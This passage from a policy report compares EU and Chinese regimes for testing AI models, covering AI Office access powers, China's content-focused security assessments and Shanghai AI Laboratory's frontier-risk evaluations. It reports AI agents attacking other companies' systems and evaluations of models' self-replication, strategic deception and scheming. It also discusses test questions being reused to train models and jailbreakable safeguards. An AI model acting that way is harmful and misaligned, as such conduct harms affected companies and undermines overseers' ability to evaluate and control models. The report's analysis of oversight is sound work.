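Article 101 sets the same maximum fine whether a provider breaks the Act's rules, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to its model or ignores a required measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but this does not appear in Article 101. A single maximum seems better, because a company with a dangerous model would otherwise have a reason to refuse the test and pay the smaller fine.

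*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send a provider its preliminary findings before fining it, and to allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets redacted, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted file under confidentiality terms. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

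The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, providers also have the procedural rights that EU product-surveillance law gives companies in general.

### What can lead to a test

The European Commission's *Article 92* contains two grounds for an evaluation:

- **Compliance.** The AI Office can test any general-purpose model if the information it has requested isn't enough to show whether the provider follows the rules.
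- **Systemic risk.** The AI Office can test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level. It doesn't have to request information first.

In both cases it must consult the AI Board, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

The systemic-risk ground is meant particularly for cases in which the Act's scientific panel has sent a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 votes if all 60 places are filled. The AI Office may test a model without an alert, and receiving one doesn't oblige it to test.

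A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has broken the rules, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission runs a tool for whistleblowers, which may be the most useful of these channels because employees can know about a skipped test long before outsiders do.

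Suppose a provider reports that its model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and outside researchers then get it to solve 60% by giving it better tools. The case could develop like this:

1. The scientific panel votes to send an alert.
2. The AI Office consults the Board. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its tests and safeguards.
3. The Commission adopts a decision demanding access, which specifies the type of access and the deadline.
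4. Its staff or outside experts run their own tests.
5. If the results are bad enough, the Commission asks for stronger safeguards or restricts the model.

### Access as deep as an employee's

Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface that lets other software send a model prompts) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The implementing regulation goes into more detail. The Commission can ask for:

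- the model's weights
- the infrastructure on which the model runs
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers are using it
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

This can amount to white-box access, the deepest of the three levels described earlier. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds so that slow connections don't disrupt tests. It can also require the provider to stop logging what the testers do, because a company could otherwise train its next model on the logged test questions.

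On paper, these rights go well beyond those of CAISI or the UK's AISI, which get only the access that developers agree to provide. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the AI Office only wanted to know whether a chatbot refuses requests for malware, it would struggle to justify asking for the model's weights. The risk of theft would also give it good reason not to hold weights it didn't need.

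The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly or recruit others through an open call, and it may keep a standing list. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any ownership or staff they share with a provider and any contracts they had with providers during at least the previous 12 months. For example, an evaluator that did paid work for Anthropic in March 2027 would have to explain that contract if the Commission wanted it to test a Google model that autumn, but the contract wouldn't automatically disqualify it.

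That flexibility is probably necessary, because evaluators often gain experience with frontier models by working with developers. Providers can object to an expert they consider biased or unqualified, and the Commission can end the appointment if the provider proves its objection.

### Before release or only after

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a "general-purpose AI model". The Act's definition of that term, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission's power is therefore clear once a provider has placed a model on the EU market, but doubtful while the model exists only in a company's laboratory. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article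 92 doesn't say this.

There are arguments that the Commission's powers apply before a model is released. Some of a provider's duties begin during training, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and have evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. It might meet these conditions if a company announced a launch for the following week and admitted that it had done no risk assessment.

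An interim order could stop a launch, but providers still wouldn't need advance approval, because a provider that hears nothing from the Commission can go ahead. A company might also be able to challenge the order legally by arguing that the Commission had used procedural rules to give itself a new power. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act don't mention interim measures, and the implementing regulation cites only the Act's provisions on arrangements for evaluations and on safeguards in fining proceedings.

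In practice, most tests would probably come after release. The full model report can arrive after launch, so the AI Office might not see the results that would make it suspicious until people were already using the model. A provider can still voluntarily offer earlier access, as American developers do with CAISI.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office prefers to use technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a provider's risk assessments with the provider and suggest improvements. The European Commission said before August that these talks would continue or intensify, and that it might use its formal powers where dialogue wasn't enough.

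The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered safety and security, including how providers used independent evaluators and monitored models after release. The other covered copyright and training data.

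Reports differ on how many companies received the safety questions. Arab48 put the number at more than 30. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission gave that figure for the safety and copyright questions combined, while Mondaq applies it to only the copyright questions. The safety questions probably went to fewer companies, since only a few build models with systemic risk.

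In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies' systems. "Investigating" may have been too strong a word, because in November Virkkunen still described investigations to Portuguese journalists as a possible next step. Lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such attacks.

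She also told them that every company had answered the August questions, and that on 6 November the Commission had sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, which is a good argument for testing, because a company can't answer questions about behaviour it doesn't know about.

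The Commission said in September that it was building secure environments to examine the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise.

The Commission has also been buying outside help. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes a €9 million tender in six lots, covering weapons risks, cybersecurity, loss of control, manipulation and wider social effects. The tender text, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, says contractors will help monitor compliance and assess risks.

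A group led by the consulting firm Capgemini will build tools for evaluating cyber risks and carry out technical assessments on demand for the AI Office, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The group includes the consultancy Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory LNE. ITPro suggests the work could lead to compulsory audits before a model's release, but that would almost certainly need a change in the law.

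### Whether the AI Office has the people and the access

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of the others have little to do with testing, since the office also has units for robotics, health and innovation policy. Pour Demain's target of 160 staff was only for supervising general-purpose models.

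The AI Office has been slow to fill its senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had hired specialists from Google and AISI but had no head of the safety unit or lead scientific adviser. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has since become the adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

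The €9 million tender is the clearest public indication of what the Commission spends on this kind of expertise. It averages €1.5 million per lot, and the total is well under a fifth of AISI's annual budget.

The office's workload is also growing. The Digital Omnibus made it responsible for AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, and for those inside very large platforms and search engines. Since 2 December it has helped enforce a ban on AI systems that create non-consensual sexual images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

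The Commission says that by August it had established "the structures and competencies needed" to use its powers. It sent information requests quickly and received replies, which supports the claim for that power, but there is no comparable evidence for testing. Forty people with contractors could probably examine a few models a year thoroughly, but they could not test every major release.

Before August, the Commission's more obvious weakness was its access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer. The threat of a fine improves the Commission's position, but that threat has much the same limits as a British law would. It may not reach a model that a company keeps within the US, such as Mythos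 5.1, and it can't override an American export order.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone will not be enough, because providers do not have to disclose choices such as how they define "safe" or when they stop testing. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The classification would help officials compare companies' reports, but they would learn more about a model that seriously worried them by testing it with their own tasks. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the developers, which could reveal problems earlier but would require many more experts.

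It is too early to call the absence of fines a failure. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of getting powers over large platforms under the Digital Services Act, but fined no platform in the first year. However, the team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience with competition law. The AI Office could gain experience by starting with an open-weight model, which its staff can download.

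## China's compulsory security assessment before public launch

Before launching a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company usually has to assess the chatbot's safety and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Providers in the EU don't have to wait for the regulator in this way. The Chinese requirement doesn't depend on training compute, so it can apply to a modest phone assistant as well as to a frontier model. The tests mostly check what a model will say and barely cover the hacking and weapons skills that American and British testers look for.

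### Which services have to file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The Measures took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

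The Measures don't define that phrase, but officials seem to read it broadly. Apple's and Samsung's phone assistants, which are neither news services nor social networks, were among seven on-device services that filed in July 2026, according to 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*.

Article 17 mentions only an algorithm filing, but the CAC runs a separate filing for generative AI services, often called the "large model filing". Companies may need both, according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq. The numbers below are for the large model filing.

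Three kinds of activity are exempt:

- research and development that doesn't involve offering a service to the public in mainland China
- an organization's internal use of generative AI
- services offered only to people outside mainland China

A developer could therefore use an unreleased model internally for months without an assessment under the Measures. Publishing a model's weights probably doesn't count as providing a service either, though a company that built a public chatbot on those weights would have to comply.

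The Measures also apply to foreign companies that serve the mainland public. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

### From the local office to the national register

Providers apply through their local cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing. Beijing had about 30% of the country's filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026).

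Applications that directly call a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter procedure called registration. For example, a travel company that added a chatbot based on Alibaba's Qwen to its app would register it with the local office and would not need its own national filing.

The number of filed services grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 on 31 October 2026, with another 955 applications registered. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October.

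It is harder to tell how long a filing takes, because the Measures set no deadline for officials and the notice doesn't give processing times. Apple's filing went through on 8 July 2026, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), but the filing number contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are the application date, the process took nearly 13 months. That may not be typical, because Apple is a foreign company whose product also relies on a Chinese partner's model.

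Apple announced the features in 2024 and repeatedly told customers that the mainland launch depended on regulatory approval, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. For Apple, the filing requirement worked much like a licensing requirement, although the word "filing" suggests record-keeping.

### Thirty-one risks, most of them about content

The Measures don't set out how to carry out the assessment, but providers can use national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is an English translation of the final text. The organizations that drafted the standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

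The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the two appendices with the risk list and testing methods are "for reference". But one of the standard's stated purposes is to support the filing process, so a provider that ignored it would be taking a risk. CSET doubts how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

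The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. For each risk, the provider needs a minimum number of test questions:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
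| Rights of others | 7 | Physical or mental harm, defamation, privacy | 20 |
| Services with higher safety needs, such as medical advice | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unhelpful answers | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them about the first two groups. The bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, so a provider can choose the subjects of the other 870. The bank must cover every language and type of output the service supports, and the provider must update the questions at least once a month.

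### Checks on the training data

The assessment starts with the data, which sets it apart from the American and British tests. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider samples it for "illegal and unhealthy" content, meaning content that presents any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The provider can't use the source if more than 5% of the sample is such content. After collection, the provider repeats the check on the data it gathered.

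The provider then filters all the data and tests the result. People inspect at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable. The software can use a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider updates every week.

Assessors also check where the data came from, including licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased ones, and people's consent to the use of their personal information. A provider that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. Providers must also regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave.

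Filtering training data can make a model safer in ways that refusal training can't, because it's harder to get a model to reveal something it never learned. But these filters screen only for the listed kinds of content. A scientific paper on making a virus more transmissible could easily pass, since it doesn't promote terrorism, insult anyone or infringe copyright.

### What a model must refuse and what it must answer

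Besides the main question bank, a provider builds two banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination. The other contains questions it should answer about China's political system, beliefs, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

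The second bank stops providers from passing the assessment with a model that refuses too much. A chatbot that refused every question mentioning the government would do very well on the first bank but fail the second. To pass both, a model would probably have to explain what the National People's Congress does but refuse to write a leaflet calling for its overthrow. Its answers must also avoid harming "the national image", which further limits how it can respond.

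A specialized model doesn't have to answer questions outside its field, but its provider must then move them to the bank of questions the model must refuse. For example, a chatbot for plumbers can leave history questions unanswered if its provider moves them to that bank.

### How many bad answers are too many

These are the pass marks with the smallest samples the standard allows:

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
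|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% | 15 refused |

An answer is unacceptable if it presents any of the 31 risks. A model has to pass each check separately. If people find 96 unacceptable answers in their sample of 1,000 and software finds 101 in a separate sample of 1,000, the model fails even though its overall failure rate is 9.85%.

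A model that gives too many unacceptable answers is unlikely to pass by luck. If it would give unacceptable answers to 11% of the questions in a bank of 2,000 (220 questions), it has about a 9% chance of passing on one random draw of 1,000. Its chance of passing both of two independent draws is less than 1%, assuming that people and software judge the answers alike.

The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, which is the bigger weakness. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank were about terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still pass, as long as it failed no more than 75 of the other questions. This might be tolerable for copyright, but it seems a poor rule for risks that could kill people. A minimum score for each risk would fix it.

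Providers may also use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. The standard doesn't clearly require them to keep a separate set for the final assessment, so a model could score well partly because it was improved using the same questions. The monthly updates to the bank help, but new questions may closely resemble old ones.

The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a provider can't rely on a filter that deletes bad answers before users see them. CAISI also switched off such filters for its capability tests.

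### Who runs the tests

The standard is written mainly for providers, who can run the whole assessment themselves. Third-party evaluators and government departments can use the same methods. The Measures don't require the CAC or the local offices to repeat a provider's tests or run their own.

Article 19 lets officials inspect providers, who must cooperate, explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and give "necessary" technical support. The Measures don't mention access to model weights or to a version of the model without safeguards, though technical support might include that access.

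The CAC's November notice gives the number of services filed but no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether a chatbot passed with 91% or 99%, or whether anyone in government tested it. The public learns about as little from the confidential reports that providers send to the EU's AI Office. Unlike the AI Office, the CAC can decline to complete a filing, which gives it strong leverage over a provider that answers its questions poorly.

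### After launch

A provider must keep monitoring the service after launch. The standard calls for enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and continuous checks of what users type in. The provider must warn users that it will suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content.

When a provider discovers illegal output, the Measures require it to stop and remove the content, retrain the model to correct the problem, and report to the authorities. The provider must also give people an easy way to complain and publish time limits for its replies. Users can also complain directly to the authorities.

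Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use. After an important update, the provider must repeat its own safety assessment and, when necessary, change or cancel its algorithm filing. The standard doesn't define "important". Among more than 1,000 services, only one large model filing changed in September and October 2026, perhaps because most updates don't require a new filing.

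Several other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal data, carry their own penalties. Where those laws don't apply, officials can warn the provider, criticize it publicly or order it to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

### Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued separate rules for services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) lists bans on content that encourages suicide, creates emotional dependence or manipulates users into irrational decisions. The rules took effect on 15 July. They don't apply to customer service, study aids or office assistants unless these also provide continuing emotional interaction.

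Providers can't offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They must send users a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user appears suicidal.

A provider has to carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial office:

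- before it launches the service or adds human-like features to an existing one
- when new technology changes the service significantly
- when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- when there is a risk to national security or the public interest

The CAC can also require an assessment in other circumstances. The legal analysis on Mondaq treats this assessment as separate from the ones required for the two filings.

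The user thresholds are a sensible way to test for a societal risk. Before launch, a company can test how its chatbot responds to a simulated message from a lonely person, but not whether real people will stop meeting their friends. Once the service has 100,000 monthly users, the company can look at how long they stay, how old they are and how often they reach a crisis, all of which the assessment covers. If a companion app launched in August and passed 100,000 monthly users in November, the company would have to assess it twice in four months.

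Provincial offices review the reports on paper every year. They can order a provider that skipped its assessment to carry one out, and can inspect its premises. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and filing before they list it. For a large company, losing its place in the app stores would be far worse than the main fines, which are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), rising to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

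Neither the list of assessment topics nor the thresholds include a pass mark for emotional dependence. If a provider reported that 3% of its users talk to the chatbot for more than five hours a day, the provincial office would have to decide whether that was too many. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the standards institute listed first among the drafters of GB/T 45654, told Xinhua that the rules still needed more detailed supervision measures and supporting standards. He encouraged providers to test their services in official "sandboxes", controlled environments for trying out new products. Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, propose evaluating risks before launch and paying more attention to users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection.

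The rules affected the market before any assessments could. Mondaq reported that the operators of several leading AI apps announced they would close their agent services on 15 July, and that some moved them to dedicated apps. One human-like service still completed the large model filing in September or October.

### Censorship, safety or a foundation for more testing

This system arguably tests little of what other governments call dangerous capability. None of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, so a model that can break into a company network by itself could pass every check. A request for nerve-agent instructions could fall under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", and the model should refuse it, but officials can't tell from a refusal whether the model could provide the instructions. The checks also cover content unrelated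 to dangerous capabilities, so a harmless model could fail for insulting national heroes.

Most of the assessment is a safeguard evaluation. It is not very demanding, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for jailbreaks. DeepSeek had completed its filing by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), but CAISI later found one of the company's models easy to jailbreak. This is imperfect evidence against the present system, since the filing came before GB/T 45654 took effect and CAISI may have tested a different version. It does show that a filed service can come from a developer whose models have weak safeguards.

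Because the standard penalizes harm to the national image, it also gives developers a reason to train models to avoid accurate criticism of the government. In the United States, CAISI counted the repetition of Communist Party narratives as a defect in DeepSeek's models, so an answer that helps a model pass China's assessment could count against it in a US evaluation.

Besides censorship, the assessment covers discrimination, privacy and the protection of children. These are real safety concerns, and CAISI and AISI mostly leave them out. Chinese users of companion apps have protections that American laws on frontier models don't provide.

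The more favourable view is that China already has compulsory testing before launch, which other countries find politically difficult to introduce. Congress and Parliament are still arguing about whether to make any government testing compulsory. Chinese providers are also used to keeping records and answering officials' questions, and regulators could add biological weapons to the risk list with 50 questions and a separate pass mark.

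This argument is convincing about the legal framework but less so about the tests. Fifty more questions would still measure only refusals. To find out what a model can do, officials would need capability evaluations like those CAISI and AISI run. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, acknowledged in its January 2026 blue book on AI safety (CAICT) that safety testing was becoming harder and that traditional management methods were hard to apply to AI.

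Officials also couldn't test 133 services this thoroughly every two months, so they would have to select the few most capable models. This is partly why the tiered testing planned in 2026 is appealing. A better test would still miss models that developers use only internally. To cover those, regulators would have to change the Measures themselves, which is a bigger step than adding questions to an appendix.

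## China's emerging tests for frontier risks

Since 2024, Chinese officials have added weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control to their published lists of AI risks. But no national rule yet clearly requires developers to test for them, and the compulsory assessment before public launch still mostly checks what a chatbot will say. State-backed laboratories and a private research group do test for frontier risks, mostly voluntarily. In 2026 several official bodies began work that could make such tests more common, though most of that work still consists of drafts and plans.

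### How weapons and loss of control entered official policy

The main documents come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the guidance of the CAC. In its first AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024, the committee briefly mentioned that AI could help malicious people learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the committee also said that in an extreme case AI might become self-aware and escape human control.

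Framework 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, went much further. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) called it perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that training gives models knowledge useful for weapons. TC260 worried that extremists could reach this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. It recommended keeping sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. The data checks for the public-launch filing don't specifically look for such material, so following this advice would remove material that they could miss.

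For loss of control, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations, with people keeping the final decision at critical stages. Its advice on open-weight models was weaker. It acknowledged that criminals could use them to train "malicious models", but its countermeasure was to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to others built on it. This mostly fails to address the danger, because a criminal who retrains an open model to write malware isn't spreading a flaw.

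TC260 called for an "AI safety assessment system" and proposed five levels of risk. The level depends on how capable the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A model used for diagnosis in every hospital would therefore rank above the same model in a recipe app.

None of this is binding, but TC260 often turns its frameworks into standards, and quickly. Four months after releasing the first framework, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard on risk levels.

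In July 2026 Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum* describes this as his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically, but cautions that he may not have meant the same thing by it as safety researchers abroad do. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

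TC260 prepared its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) with research institutes and companies and released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, TC260 describes a leap in automated, large-scale cyberattacks and signs that AI is starting to improve itself. It wants people to watch whether AI could develop beyond their ability to foresee and control it.

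The biggest structural change is that AI agents and robots now have their own risk categories, according to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews. An appendix recommends giving each agent an identity and as few permissions as possible, and having a person approve risky actions. A company could do all of this without testing the underlying model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to hack into a bank. The committee also counts foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk, so "AI safety" in Chinese documents covers more than it usually does elsewhere.

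### CnAISDA is mostly a diplomatic body

The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study based partly on dozens of interviews, found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions. It also advised the government but did not test models itself.

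The association is a coalition of existing institutions. Tsinghua University is at its centre and provides its address and telephone number. Three members have done substantial evaluation work:

- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry

Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little history in AI safety. Its role may be to coordinate the other members or to represent industry. The association's best-known figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science.

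Under this structure, the government doesn't have to choose one institution as its official tester, but no institution clearly has the job. If British officials wanted a joint test with China, CnAISDA could bring the right people together, but one of its members would have to run the test and persuade a developer to cooperate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", and lists eight ministries and other state bodies with a stake in the subject, besides networks such as CnAISDA.

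Even the association's diplomatic role may not last. Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that an international AI organization backed by China would take over that role.

### Yellow lines and red lines at Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed, has published one of the most detailed Chinese evaluations of frontier risk. It worked with Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and Singapore, on a risk framework and released it during the 2025 World AI Conference along with test results, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

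*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's technical report, presents the results for seven areas, from hacking to collusion between AI systems. For each area, the evaluators considered where someone might deploy the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities the model would need. For example, a model that can write malware is more worrying on a criminal's own computer than in a monitored company product.

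The evaluators then compared the models with two thresholds. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. Together they create three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

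No model crossed a red line. The main results for six of the seven areas were:

| Risk area | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research outside human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
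| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Evaluators could not rule out yellow for most models |

The last result shows only that the tests could not rule out the yellow zone, which is much weaker than a finding that the models were in it. The evaluators wanted more detailed work on how an attack might happen before they claimed anything further. The persuasion result is more definite and is consistent with the later finding by AISI and Oxford that AI systems can be more persuasive than experts.

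The 2025 hacking result is too old to be a reliable guide to current models. A year later, Kimi K3 succeeded in AISI's simulated network attack. That was a different test, so it doesn't prove that Kimi K3 would cross the laboratory's yellow line.

The laboratory also set its own thresholds, much as developers do under the EU's Code of Practice, and it cannot require a company to act when a model crosses one. Because it builds models too, it isn't entirely disinterested.

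Concordia AI, which runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. After launching a second version of the platform on 19 July, it reported in *AI Safety in China* that its risk indices had risen several-fold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests between versions could explain part of the rise.

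### A state benchmark that is ahead of its published results

CAICT probably comes closest among the state institutes to testing commercial models regularly. It launched an AI safety benchmark in 2024 and expanded it on 10 February 2026. Version 2.0 adds tests for frontier risks such as deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as for agents and sectors such as energy and finance, according to issue 26 of AI Safety in China.

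The published results have been much narrower. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the first benchmark already included topics such as "appeal for power", but the results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. All fifteen models in CAICT's 2025 report hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Later that year, the institute added results on the security of coding models.

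CAICT's first results for 2026, on AI agents that run on users' own devices, are closer to the concerns of foreign testers. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The finding is useful because a provider could pass the compulsory content assessment with an agent that refuses to describe a crime but will help carry one out.

CAICT has usually left out the names of the models it tested, which makes its results less useful to the public. If "Model C" accepted 60% of malicious tasks, a phone owner couldn't tell whether it was on their phone. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in version 2.0, so a risk's inclusion in the new frontier section didn't mean that CAICT was already testing for it.

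### What officials decided and proposed in 2026

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | TC260 creates an AI Safety Working Group | Decided |
| 18 May | The national emergency response team announces AI cybersecurity testing | Announced, with the policy listed as under deliberation |
| 27 May | A justice official promises faster research on a comprehensive AI law | Research, with no government bill |
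| 29 June | The State Council calls for better testing and certification | Policy direction |
| 15 July | TC260 publishes a standard with five levels of application risk | Draft, and not mandatory |
| Mid-2026 | A research centre led by the industry ministry starts a safety benchmark | Under construction |

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the new working group. His deputies include officials from CAICT and CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, so some of the people who test models will also help write the standards. At the first meeting, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognize one another's evaluation results. But the six priorities that TC260 published in April include agents, companion services and guardrails, and none specifically concerns measuring a model's skill at hacking or weapons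 design.

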